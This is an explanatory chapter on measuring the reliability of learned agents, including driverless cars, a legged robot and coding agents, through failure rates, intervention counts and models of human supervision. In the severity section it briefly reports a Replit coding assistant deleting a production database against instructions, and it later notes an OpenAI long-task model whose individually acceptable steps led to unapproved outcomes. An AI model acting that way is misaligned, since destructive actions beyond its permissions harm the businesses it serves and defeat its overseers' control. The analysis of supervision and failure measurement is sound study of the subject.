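# Measuring the reliability of deployed learned agents in rare conditions

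## What a reliability rate measures

A learned agent is a system that acts in the world or on software, and whose behaviour comes largely from training rather than hand-written rules. Examples include driverless cars, many mobile robots, and language-model programs that edit code or manage databases for users. Engineers cannot determine from its source code how such a system will behave, so developers, regulators and buyers rely heavily on its record in use. They usually summarise that record as a rate, such as crashes per million miles or failed tasks per thousand.

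A reliability rate is the number of failures divided by exposure. A failure is any event that a stated definition counts against the agent. Exposure is the amount of use over which failures were counted, in units such as miles, hours, tasks, or conversation turns. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding what to include in each number.

### Counting failures and exposure

NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of the US standards institute's engineering handbook, leaves it to the engineer and the customer to define a failure. Their definition can change the failure rate several-fold. For *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reviewed the crash reports that driverless-car companies filed from 2021 to 2024. Federal rules at the time required companies to report even a scraped undercarriage, which a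 human driver would not report. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, the researchers judged only 22% serious enough for a reasonable person to report to the police.

A crash rate also depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. US police recorded 5,930,496 crashes in 2022, involving 10,528,849 vehicles, over about 3.2 trillion miles of driving. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis and publishes its own crash rates, points out that this is 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Only the crashed-vehicle figure is comparable with a fleet operator's, since an operator counts its own vehicles. Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had crashed at eight times the human rate over 800,000 miles. It took the human rate to be one crash per 500,000 miles, or 2 per million, which appears to be the per-crash figure.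 Measured against 3.3 per million, Tesla's rate would be a little under five times the human rate, before any correction for minor crashes that a human driver would not report.

Exposure, in this case the distance driven, matters at least as much. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, compared companies that tested self-driving cars in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's cars had 224 disengagements (exits from autonomous driving mode), almost four times as many as the 58 at Zoox, a smaller company. But Waymo's cars drove far more miles, and Zoox's rate of 0.593 disengagements per 1,000 miles was about seven times Waymo's rate of 0.083.

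Public records often lack the denominator needed to calculate a rate. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects reports of crashes involving automated vehicles under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. The agency warns that a company with more crashes may operate more cars for many more miles. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, which volunteers its driverless mileage. Such data are even scarcer for software agents. Pan and colleagues found incident registries useful for classifying causes but not for estimating rates, because nobody had recorded the underlying task-hours or tool calls.

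Exposure should be measured by the use that puts the agent at risk. In *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021) prefer to measure it in miles for a car and in number of calls for an algorithm, rather than in calendar time. Calendar time includes days when a car is parked and has little chance of crashing.

### The reliability triangle

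Even a correctly calculated rate is incomplete on its own. Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim is valid only when it comes with a definition of failure, a specification of the operating conditions and the evidence for it. They draw these as the corners of a "reliability triangle".

Waymo's figure of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles comes with a definition of failure, a set of conditions and a body of evidence. A failure is a crash in which any road user reports an injury, whoever was at fault. The conditions are driverless operation in the Phoenix, San Francisco Bay, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta areas. The evidence is the crash reports from 271.3 million such miles, up to the end of June 2026. Quoting the rate without the list of cities implies that it also applies in places like Minnesota in January, for which there is no evidence.

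For a software agent, the definition of failure has to cover how the agent did the job as well as the result. Under the definition that Pan and colleagues recommend, an agent that finishes a task by using a password without permission has failed. The conditions include the users, tools and permissions. A change of model, prompt or tool can invalidate earlier evidence about the parts it affects, which then need new tests.

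Developers call the conditions in which they intend an agent to work its operational design domain. They might describe it as "city streets, speeds up to 45 mph". For a learned agent, Hong and colleagues treat the training data as part of the operating environment too, so an object absent from training lies outside the intended conditions even if it appears on an approved street. Any written description of the domain is therefore incomplete, because nobody can list everything that the training data left out.

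This also means that an agent has no single true reliability rate. The National Research Council's *Reliability Metrics* (2015), written about US defence systems, points out that any machine's reliability depends on its conditions, stresses and patterns of use, which vary. Waymo's injury-crash rate, for example, ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, though chance accounts for some of that difference.

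### The binomial and Poisson models

An observed rate is partly luck, and two probability models describe how much luck to expect. The binomial model suits separate trials, such as tasks that an agent either completes or fails. If each of $n$ tasks fails with probability $p$, the chance of exactly $k$ failures is

$$P(K=k)=\binom{n}{k}p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

The expected number of failures is $np$, and the natural estimate of $p$ is $k/n$.

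Driving does not divide neatly into trials, because a crash can happen at any point along a mile. For events of this sort statisticians generally use the Poisson model. With a rate of $\lambda$ failures per unit of exposure and a total exposure of $T$,

$$P(N=k)=\frac{(\lambda T)^{k}}{k!}\,e^{-\lambda T}.$$

If failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$ over an exposure $T$, such as miles driven, the expected count is $\lambda T$, and $k$ observed failures give an estimate of $k/T$ for $\lambda$. When failures are rare and trials many, the binomial and Poisson models agree closely, with $np$ in place of $\lambda T$. An agent that fails one task in a thousand has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a failure, and a car that averages one failure per million miles has about the same chance of driving a million miles without one. A million miles without a failure is therefore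 weak evidence that the car fails less than once per million miles. Confidence bounds quantify the strength of this evidence.

Both models assume that failures are independent, so that one failure makes the next neither more nor less likely. They also assume a constant chance of failure, with the same $p$ in every trial or the same $\lambda$ in every mile. The National Research Council says such assumptions are routine in defence testing because they keep the analysis simple, and notes that a constant rate presupposes constant operating conditions.

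Learned agents can violate both assumptions. Cars in a fleet commonly run the same software, so one flooded underpass can cause several of them to fail in one evening. A software update can change the rate overnight. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same language model strongly tended to fail together, so having a second agent check the first gave less protection than it would have if their failures were independent.

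If the rate changes over time in a way that analysts can model, they can replace the constant $\lambda$ with a rate curve $\lambda(u)$. Hong and colleagues set out the standard extension, in which the expected count between times $s$ and $t$ is the area under that curve, $\int_s^t \lambda(u)\,du$, instead of a single rate times the exposure. This accounts for a trend but not for failures that come in clusters.

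Analysts can check for clustering by comparing the scatter in the counts with the scatter that a Poisson model predicts. If the model fits, the ratio of observed to predicted scatter is about 1. Pan and colleagues calculated this ratio for the monthly California data, after allowing for mileage and a steady trend. It was close to 1 for Cruise (1.09) and Zoox (1.12), but 2.03 for Waymo and 2.99 for Pony AI. This excess scatter, called overdispersion, means that the Poisson formula understates the uncertainty. Waymo's rate had seemed to be falling slightly, but after correcting for overdispersion, Pan and colleagues could no longer distinguish the trend from zero.

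The inverse of the rate, $1/\lambda$, is the mean time or mean distance between failures, and is usually estimated as $T/k$. "One failure per million miles" and "a million miles between failures" mean the same thing, but the second is easier to misread as a promise of a million miles without a failure. Under the Poisson model, the car has a 63% chance of failing before it gets that far. Distances between failures also make comparisons harder. In an example Waymo takes from a published checklist for studies of this kind, going from 750,000 to 1,000,000 miles per crash and going from 250,000 to 500,000 both add 250,000 miles, but the first change removes a quarter of the crashes and the second removes half.

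### Severity

The failures that are easiest to count are mostly the least important. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of the collisions Waymo has reported to the regulator changed each party's speed by less than 1 mph. Such contacts usually leave dents and scratches. Waymo's failure rates fall steeply as the definition of failure gets narrower.

| Failure definition | Rate per million miles | Approximate count in 271.3 million miles |
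|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 180 |
| Crash with an airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 80 |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 3 |

Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in the same areas is 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had nearly 60 such crashes over the distance Waymo's cars drove, compared with Waymo's three. That is a convincing difference in the overall rate, but three crashes are far too few to show which conditions produce serious crashes, even though they come from the largest public record of driverless driving.

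Software agents have the same problem in a less visible form. Developers mostly judge them by the share of tasks they complete, and Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, object that this puts a harmless formatting error on a level with a deleted file. Among their examples is a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a production database, the live data of a working business, despite instructions forbidding it. They propose to measure how often an agent breaks a constraint separately from how bad the breach is, and then to multiply:

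$$\text{risk}=P(\text{violation})\times E[\text{severity}\mid\text{violation}].$$

The severity weights are 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Multiplying the breach rate by these weights improves on a bare success rate, but the result can still mislead because the worst possible event counts for only four times as much as a trivial one. An agent with a low-severity breach in one task in 100 gets a risk of 0.0025, and so does an agent with a high-severity breach in one task in 400, even though the high-severity breach could be the loss of a firm's customer records. Rabanser and colleagues seem aware of this danger, since they keep safety out of their overall reliability score on the ground that averaging would hide the catastrophic harm done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

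### Rare conditions, rare failures and novel settings

People tend to say "edge case" for several different things, and the differences matter because each calls for different evidence.

A rare condition is a circumstance that occurs in the agent's operating record but makes up a very small share of its exposure. For a driverless car, it might be a police officer waving traffic through a red light. For a software agent, it might be a tool that times out or returns a garbled response. Rabanser and colleagues create such faults deliberately to compare the agent's success with and without them. The agent may perform well in a rare condition, since the term describes only the circumstances.

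A rare failure is an infrequent bad outcome, whether it happens in ordinary or unusual conditions. A serious-injury crash is a rare failure even on a dry, familiar street at noon, and so is deleting a live database during routine maintenance. Some failures are rare only because the condition that triggers them is rare, and an agent with such failures can be very dangerous whenever that condition arises.

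A novel setting is a place, use or situation for which there is little or no operating record, or where the mix of conditions differs from the one behind the record. Driving in snow is an example. Waymo acknowledges that the cities in its published comparison get no appreciable snowfall, so neither its own rate nor the human benchmark covers snow. More miles in Phoenix will eventually produce more encounters with police officers at red lights, but no driving in snow. A software agent enters a novel setting when a company that has used it to answer customers' questions lets it issue refunds.

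### An example fleet

Suppose a company runs a fleet of identical driverless cars and uses one fixed definition of failure. The fleet drives 99.9% of its miles in ordinary conditions, where it fails once per million miles. It drives the other 0.1% in one rare condition, where it fails 200 times per million miles.

| Condition | Share of miles | Failures per million miles in that condition |
|---|---|---|
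| Ordinary | 99.9% | 1 |
| Rare | 0.1% | 200 |

The shares make up the fleet's condition mix, and each figure in the last column is a condition-specific rate: failures in one kind of condition divided by the exposure in that condition. In this example, failures within each condition are independent and occur at a constant rate, so the Poisson model holds exactly. On a real road it is only an approximation. The rare condition could be dense fog or a burst water main, since the arithmetic depends only on its share of the miles and its failure rate.

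## Rates based on human interventions

Companies usually have a person supervise a new agent during testing, and often long afterwards. The supervisor sits in the driver's seat, walks behind the robot or watches the agent's work on a screen, and steps in when something looks wrong. This prevents many of the failures that a crash rate would count, so developers instead count interventions, which are acts by which the supervisor stops, corrects or takes over from the agent.

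Interventions are much more common than crashes, so a developer can estimate the intervention rate from far less driving. But the rate depends on the supervisor as well as the agent. The same agent will look less reliable with a nervous supervisor than with an inattentive one, because the nervous supervisor intervenes more often.

### From an intervention to a rate

Every intervention starts when either the agent hands over control or the supervisor takes it. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data from Autonomous Vehicles* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) describes both for road tests in California, where the car may give a warning or the test driver may judge it unsafe to continue. The driver's threshold for taking over depends on temperament and instructions. One company may tell its drivers to take over at the first doubt, while another may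 tell them to wait until they see a real danger.

The system then logs the event, typically with the time, the place and a cause. If a driver holds a foot over the brake but doesn't press it, the system logs nothing, even if the car nearly crashed.

Next, analysts choose a rule for grouping log entries into interventions. Depending on the rule, a driver who brakes, releases the brake and brakes again within three seconds has intervened once or twice.

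Last comes the division by exposure. For cars, the usual figure is

$$\text{miles per disengagement}=\frac{D}{n},$$

where $D$ is the distance driven in autonomous mode and $n$ is the number of disengagements. For software agents, exposure can be the number of steps $K$ (single actions, such as editing a file) or the number of sessions $S$ (continuous pieces of work with one user). The two rates are linked:

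$$\frac{n}{S}=\frac{n}{K}\times\frac{K}{S}.$$

The number of interventions per session depends on how long the session is. If users step in at 2% of steps, a 50-step session has one intervention on average and a 200-step session has four, even though the agent is no worse at any single step.

### A counting rule at work in the forest

The choice of rule can change the result more than a real improvement would. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (Mattamala, Chebrolu and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 missions to map trees in Finland, Britain and Switzerland with a four-legged robot called ANYmal between May 2023 and July 2024. A safety operator followed with a remote control and overrode the robot to prevent collisions or get it out of dead ends.

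In principle, every command from the remote control was an intervention. But the commands were sparse and operators differed in how they reacted, so the team merged all commands within a 10-second window into one intervention. They then took the $N$ stretches of each mission that the robot walked by itself, with lengths $d_i$ and durations $t_i$, and calculated the mean distance between interventions (MDBI) and the mean time between interventions (MTBI):

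$$\text{MDBI}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}d_i,\qquad \text{MTBI}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}t_i.$$

On its first mission in Finland, the robot walked 270 metres with two interventions, which divided the walk into three stretches averaging 84.8 metres. If each intervention had consisted of three quick commands and the team had counted every command, the same walk would have had six interventions and seven stretches averaging about 36 metres. But merging commands into one intervention can undercount problems, because two unrelated problems within ten seconds count as one.

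Mattamala and colleagues scored each of the three missions without interventions at its full length. One of these missions has the best score of all 16, 233.6 metres. That score is only a lower bound, because nobody knows how much farther the robot would have walked before it needed help. The length of the last stretch in every other mission is also a lower bound, because the mission ended before another intervention.

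The rate also depends on how the missions are averaged. The robot walked a total of 4,121 metres with 67 interventions, or about 62 metres per intervention by the formula used for cars. Averaging the 16 mission scores gives 70 metres, and averaging all the individual stretches gives about 46. If one team reported 70 and another reported 46, a reader might see a large difference between two robots that had performed identically.

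All three figures treat every intervention alike. Most interventions lasted less than 20 seconds or covered less than 5 metres, and helped the robot when it could not find a path. In one Finnish mission, however, the robot sank into a bog up to its body and the team had to end the mission. The interventions also tended to come in bursts in certain parts of a mission. Mattamala and colleagues describe the gaps between them as Poisson-distributed, but such bursts are a sign of clustering, which the constant-rate Poisson model does not allow.

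The figures also leave out the hardest ground. In Switzerland, much of the forest was too overgrown for the robot, so the team picked a plot with less undergrowth. The robot still tripped and fell in dense undergrowth there, but an operator was steering it, in an area where the team had been unable to use it autonomously. Its autonomous record therefore excludes both the fall and the distance it could not walk alone.

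### California's disengagement reports

The best-known intervention data come from California. Since 2014 the state has required companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to report each year how often a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or other concern. The reports give the date, place and a description of the cause for each of these disengagements, along with each car's monthly autonomous mileage.

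Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). They do not have to report driving on private roads or in other states, simulated driving, or tests of driver-assistance systems that leave part of the driving to a person. They also do not have to report disengagements in commercial services, which run under a deployment permit. The figures therefore exclude Waymo's driverless taxi service in California, the part of its operation that most people would want to know about.

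*New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles …* reports that Nuro, which is preparing a robotaxi service with Uber, averaged 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 and 646 in 2025. The publisher, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, was campaigning against an Uber ballot measure on liability at the time, but the arithmetic is right.

| Company and year | Autonomous test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
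|---|---|---|---|
| Nuro, 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 |
| Nuro, 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |
| Waymo, 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox, 2025 | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |

At its 2024 rate, Nuro would have had about 77 disengagements over its 2025 mileage. It had 244, and chance could not plausibly explain the difference, even with a good deal of overdispersion. The software may have got worse, or the company may have moved to harder streets, changed its vehicles or told its drivers to take over sooner. We cannot tell which from the counts alone.

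Comparisons between companies are harder still. Between 2017 and 2019, Waymo drove about seven times as far per disengagement as Zoox, but in 2025 Zoox drove three times as far per disengagement as Waymo. Zoox may really have overtaken Waymo, or the two may have been testing different things. The state licensing agency, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), warns against using the reports to compare companies.

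The companies have long objected to the figures. When the DMV published its data for 2019, Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication, reported several of their complaints. Waymo said that disengagements gave no relevant insight into its system's capabilities. Kyle Vogt, a founder of Cruise, called the reports "woefully inadequate for most uses beyond those of the DMV" and suggested reviewing large amounts of raw video instead. Cruise did all its California testing in San Francisco, while several rivals also drove in suburbs and on freeways, where drivers usually need to intervene less, so a company could improve its figure by choosing easier roads.

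Chris Urmson, the head of Aurora, raised the more serious objection that measuring a company by its disengagement rate creates an odd incentive, because test drivers feel pressure from the number when they decide what to do. If that pressure makes drivers slower to take over, the measure makes the tests more dangerous as well as less accurate.

There is still a good case for keeping the data. In 2020, these reports were the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in autonomy, told Claims Journal that some of the companies' objections were valid but that others seemed disingenuous, because the companies did not adequately explain the circumstances of each disengagement. The rules already required them to describe conditions such as weather, traffic and roadworks. The Californian reports also include mileage, which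 the federal crash reports lack.

The objections are strong enough to rule out ranking companies by these rates, but they are weaker against using a company's own record to raise questions about it. Nuro's figures give a regulator good reason to ask what happened, though they do not prove that its software deteriorated.

In February 2026, the California DMV expected to finalise new rules within the year that would replace disengagement reports. It proposed to collect data on crashes, traffic violations recorded by police, system failures that affect driving, cases in which a driverless test car becomes immobilised, and hard braking. It defined hard braking as a drop in speed of at least 3 metres per second, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more. A sensor can apply that definition without anyone judging whether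 a situation felt unsafe. The definition excludes dangerous behaviour that involves no braking, such as running a red light, though the police-recorded violations might include it. Companies would also have to report mileage from commercial service as well as from testing.

### Two analyses of 479 disengagements

Companies began giving the exact date of each disengagement in December 2017, having previously reported only monthly totals. Hong, Min and colleagues used the dates from the next two years to ask whether the cars were improving. They modelled disengagements as recurrent events, meaning events that can happen to the same car many times, and allowed the rate to change over time. For car $i$ on day $t$, the expected rate per day is

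$$\lambda_i(t)=\lambda_0(t)\,x_i(t),$$

where $x_i(t)$ is the distance the car drove that day, in thousands of miles, and $\lambda_0(t)$ is the number of disengagements per thousand miles at that point in the study. If $\lambda_0$ is 0.1, a car that drives 50 miles in a day has an expected 0.005 disengagements. The companies reported mileage only by month, so the model spreads each month's miles evenly over its days.

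For the shape of $\lambda_0(t)$, they tried three curves that software engineers use to describe a program whose failures become rarer as people find and fix its faults. The simplest, the Musa–Okumoto curve, is

$$\lambda_0(t)=\frac{\theta_2}{1+\theta_1\theta_2 t}.$$

The rate starts at $\theta_2$ and then declines, faster for larger values of $\theta_1$. If $\theta_1$ is zero, the rate is constant, which was the best fit for Zoox. The researchers also fitted a spline, a flexible curve, to see whether the simpler curves missed anything.

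Researchers concluded that Waymo, Cruise and Pony AI had improved. Pony AI's apparent hundredfold improvement is weakly supported, because all its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little.

The researchers also tested whether some cars were persistently worse than others. They multiplied each car's rate by a separate factor, with an average of 1 across the fleet, and estimated how much the factors varied. The variation was close to zero at all four companies. After adjusting for mileage, cars from the same company had similar rates, as expected if they ran the same software.

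Pan and colleagues went back to the same 479 disengagements in 2026. They took the data from DR-AIR, a public repository that Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, set up because companies keep most of their reliability data private. Their model is simpler. It adds up each company's disengagements by month and fits a steady trend:

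$$E[N_t]=x_t\,e^{\alpha+\beta t},$$

where $N_t$ is the number of disengagements in month $t$ and $x_t$ is that month's mileage. The slope $\beta$ is approximately the proportional change in the rate each month, so $-0.021$ means a fall of about 2% a month.

| Company | Disengagements | Rate per 1,000 miles at start and end, recurrent-event model | Monthly slope in the 2026 reanalysis | Standard error after allowing for overdispersion |
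|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | about 0.1 to 0.05 | −0.021 | 0.016 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.2 to about 0.05 | −0.072 | 0.012 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 10 to about 0.1 | −0.146 | 0.042 |
| Zoox | 58 | about 0.6 throughout | +0.008 | 0.023 |

The standard error describes how far chance would typically move the estimated slope. To allow for overdispersion, the analysts multiplied it by the square root of the ratio of observed to predicted scatter, which raised Waymo's standard error from 0.011 to 0.016. This put Waymo's slope 1.3 standard errors below zero instead of 1.9. Researchers usually want about two before they call a trend real. The downward trends at Cruise and Pony AI still met that threshold after the correction.

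Waymo may still have improved. A rate that falls by 2% a month falls by about 40% over two years, and noisy data could hide a gain that large. Pan and colleagues conclude that the honest course for Waymo was to keep monitoring rather than report progress.

Hong, Min and colleagues found no persistently bad cars, so differences between vehicles are an unlikely source of the noise. Their spline also fitted Waymo's record much better than any of the smooth curves did, which suggests ups and downs that the whole fleet shared. Changes in the routes, the make-up of the fleet or the drivers' instructions could produce that pattern.

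### The supervisor as a detector

Dangerous situations in which the driver did nothing produce no log entry, so neither statistical model can include them. We can think of the driver as an imperfect detector who misses some dangerous situations and intervenes in some safe ones.

Let $h$ be the rate of impending failures, which are situations that would end in a failure if nobody stepped in. Let $s$ be the share of them that the supervisor catches in time, and let $f$ be the rate of unneeded interventions, in situations that would have ended safely anyway. The rate of interventions $I$ and the rate of uncaught failures $U$ are then

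$$I=sh+f,\qquad U=(1-s)h.$$

Suppose an agent has 10 impending failures per 1,000 hours and its supervisor makes 5 unneeded interventions in the same time. If the supervisor is attentive and catches 95% of the impending failures, the supervisor intervenes 14.5 times and misses 0.5 failures. If the supervisor becomes less attentive and catches only 60%, interventions fall to 11 and missed failures rise to 4.

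| Case | $h$ | $s$ | $f$ | Interventions per 1,000 hours | Uncaught failures per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive supervisor | 10 | 0.95 | 5 | 14.5 | 0.5 |
| Same agent, less attentive supervisor | 10 | 0.60 | 5 | 11 | 4 |
| Better agent, attentive supervisor | 6.3 | 0.95 | 5 | 11 | 0.3 |
| Same agent, nervous supervisor | 10 | 0.95 | 15 | 24.5 | 0.5 |

A company that tracked only interventions would report the same 24% improvement whether its agent had become better or its supervisor had stopped paying attention and was letting eight times as many failures through. The intervention rate is a single number that depends on three unknowns, so more mileage will not separate them.

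$s$ is likely to change, because supervisors get tired and may relax as an agent improves and they have less to do. The pressure that Urmson described could lower both $s$ and $f$. The share caught also depends on the kind of failure. A car that drifts slowly towards a kerb gives its driver several seconds to react, while a sudden swerve may give none. A software agent can delete a file before its user has read the command. Intervention logs therefore tend to over-represent slow and visible failures.

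Estimating $s$ requires information about what the supervisor missed. A second person can look for these misses in recordings of all the driving, including the parts without interventions. If this reviewer independently identifies 50 impending failures and the supervisor had acted on 40 of them, the estimate of $s$ is 0.8. This assumes that the reviewer's 50 are typical of all impending failures. The estimate will be too high if both people miss the subtle ones.

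### Replaying an intervention in simulation

A developer can also try to find out which interventions were needed by rerunning each scene in a simulator to see what would have happened if the supervisor had done nothing. This is called counterfactual replay.

The developer uses the log from the seconds before the takeover to rebuild the scene in simulation, including the road, the car's position and speed, and the movements of everyone nearby. The simulation starts at the moment of the intervention and runs for several seconds with the same driving software in control. The developer then checks whether the outcome meets the definition of a failure, such as a collision.

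Because small differences in timing can decide whether two cars touch, it makes sense to run each scene many times with slightly different behaviour. If a simulated collision follows in 30 of 100 runs, that intervention counts as 0.3 of a prevented failure. Adding these probabilities over all $n$ interventions gives an estimate of the failures the supervisor prevented:

$$\widehat{shT}=\sum_{j=1}^{n}p_j,$$

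where $T$ is the exposure and $p_j$ is the estimated probability that intervention $j$ prevented a failure. Subtracting this sum from $n$ gives an estimate of the unneeded interventions, $fT$.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the other people in the scene. After the takeover, the log records how they reacted to the human driver, but they might have reacted differently to the software. If the simulator replays their recorded movements, a cyclist may ride into the simulated car because the real car was somewhere else. If it uses a model of human behaviour, the result depends on how alert the simulated people are. If simulated drivers always brake in time, nearly every intervention will look unnecessary.

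Simulating what would have happened without the intervention depends on other assumptions too. The simulated sensors have to mislead the software in the same way the real ones did, or the error that alarmed the driver may disappear. The developer has to use the software version from the day of the intervention, because a newer version would only show whether the problem has since gone away. The simulation also has to run long enough, because a car that turns onto a tram track may be safe for the next ten seconds and still be hit by a tram later.

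Even a perfect simulator would not correct for an inattentive supervisor, because there is no intervention to replay when the supervisor misses a danger. In the worked example, replay would correctly count 9.5 needed interventions per 1,000 hours with the attentive supervisor and 6 with the less attentive one, so the agent would still seem to have improved.

Replay is easier in some ways for a coding agent than for a self-driving car. A developer can restore a copy of the files and let the agent continue, without having to simulate pedestrians. But the agent's output varies from run to run, so the developer needs more than one continuation, and someone still has to judge whether the finished work is acceptable. If the user interrupted to supply information the agent did not have, the developer also has to decide whether not having it was the agent's failure.

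### Interruptions of coding agents

The largest set of data on human supervision outside driving comes from coding agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) studied the use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands. Among Anthropic's employees, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

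The drop from 5.4 to 3.3 could mean fewer mistakes, less supervision or shorter sessions. The higher success rate makes the first explanation more likely, but this evidence is weakened because Anthropic used Claude itself to judge each task's difficulty and success. The users were also Anthropic employees, whose habits may differ from those of other users.

In Anthropic's data from the wider public, by contrast, people with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. Counting every interruption as a failure would imply that the agent fails nearly twice as often for more experienced users.

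A change in how people supervise is a better explanation. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, so a new user can refuse a bad action and rarely needs to interrupt. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose with experience to more than 40% among users with 750 sessions. With automatic approval on, users have to interrupt the agent to stop a bad action. Anthropic adds that experienced users may also be attempting harder tasks.

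Counting interruptions per turn rather than per hour could also produce some of the difference, because turns vary widely in length. A typical turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest run for more than 45 minutes. If a new user's turns averaged 45 seconds and an expert's averaged 90, the expert would interrupt slightly less often per hour, about once every 17 minutes compared with once every 15 for the new user.

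Many interruptions are not responses to failures at all. From a sample of 500,000, classified by Claude, Anthropic published the most common reasons.

| Reason for the interruption | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to do the next step personally | 7% |
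| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

At least 19% of interruptions (the total of the last three rows) were not prompted by any obvious problem. In the detector model, these interruptions count toward $f$. Even the largest category includes both mistakes by the agent and cases where the user had forgotten to provide information.

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. The disengagement rate in California's road tests includes disengagements that start with a warning from the car, but the interruption rate for a coding agent excludes the agent's own questions. A developer could therefore lower the interruption rate by training the agent to ask more questions, whether or not its work improved.

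People also seem to supervise agents least on the tasks where mistakes are most likely. In a separate analysis of software that customers build on its models, Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. If harder tasks bring more impending failures and less supervision, $h$ rises as $s$ falls, and the number of interventions may barely change.

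The internal decline and the experts' higher rate both come from counting what users did, so neither measures reliability. Turning either into a failure rate would require checking which interruptions were needed and examining the work that users let through.

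## Failure rates per interaction in language-model agents

Developers can find a language-model agent's failures by recording everything it writes and does and having a grader review the transcripts, rather than relying on users' interruptions. The grader is usually another language model, because people cannot read hundreds of thousands of conversations. The result is a failure rate per interaction, such as 35 failures per 100,000 replies. This rate depends heavily on what counts as one interaction, and when failures are this rare, even a small grader error rate can exceed the failure rate being measured.

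### Turns, tool calls, conversations and tasks

Developers commonly measure exposure in turns (one reply each), tool calls, sessions (or conversations), or tasks. A tool call is an action within a turn, such as running a command or querying a database. A task is a job with a defined end and may take one or more turns.

The choice of unit can change which agent looks more reliable. Suppose two agents each fail one task in 10, but the first makes 10 tool calls per task and the second makes 50. The first then has one failure per 100 calls, and the second has one per 500. Measured per call, the second agent looks five times as reliable, though users of both agents see the same share of tasks fail.

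Grading single steps misses some failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that the existing pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI points out that each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to an outcome that nobody would have approved.

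If each turn fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that a conversation of $n$ turns contains at least one failure is

$$P=1-(1-p)^n.$$

If failures are independent, an agent that fails in 0.1% of turns has at least one failure in about 4.9% of 50-turn conversations and 18% of 200-turn ones. The failure rate per turn, $p$, can also be calculated from the share of $n$-turn conversations that contain a failure, $P$, as $p=1-(1-P)^{1/n}$. If 1.9% of 50-turn conversations contain a failure, the rate is about 38 per 100,000 turns. A company could truthfully quote either figure for the same agent, and most readers would find the rate per turn more reassuring.

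Turns in one conversation are rarely independent, however. An agent that misreads a request will often keep misreading it, so failures cluster in certain conversations. Suppose that 1% of conversations involve a kind of request that makes the agent fail in 10% of turns, and that it never fails in other conversations. The average failure rate is still 0.1% per turn, but only about 1% of 50-turn conversations contain a failure. Among 50-turn conversations with that kind of request, more than 99% contain a failure, so users who make such requests face a much higher risk than the average.

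The share of conversations with at least one failure lies between $p$ and $np$, here 0.1% and 5%, regardless of how failures on different turns depend on each other. It is 0.1% if a conversation that fails once fails on every turn, and 5% if no conversation fails more than once. The 4.9% calculated by assuming independence is close to the worst case.

These limits assume that 0.1% is the average over all 50 turns. If a developer measures the rate in short conversations and the agent gets worse as a conversation goes on, the true share can exceed 5%.

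### Longer tasks

Several experiments suggest that agents often do worse on long tasks than a constant risk of failure per step would imply. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports 23,392 runs of ten models on tasks of four lengths. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks. If its risk per step were constant, it would have completed $0.758^4$, or 33%, of tasks about four times as long, but it completed 22%.

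The paper attributes such shortfalls to errors that persist from one step to the next. Persistence alone cannot explain them, because at a fixed error rate per step it concentrates the errors in fewer runs, leaving more runs without any. Qwen3 30B must therefore have made errors at a higher rate on the longer tasks. Not every model did worse than the formula predicts. Average success across the ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, well above the 34% that $0.763^4$ would give.

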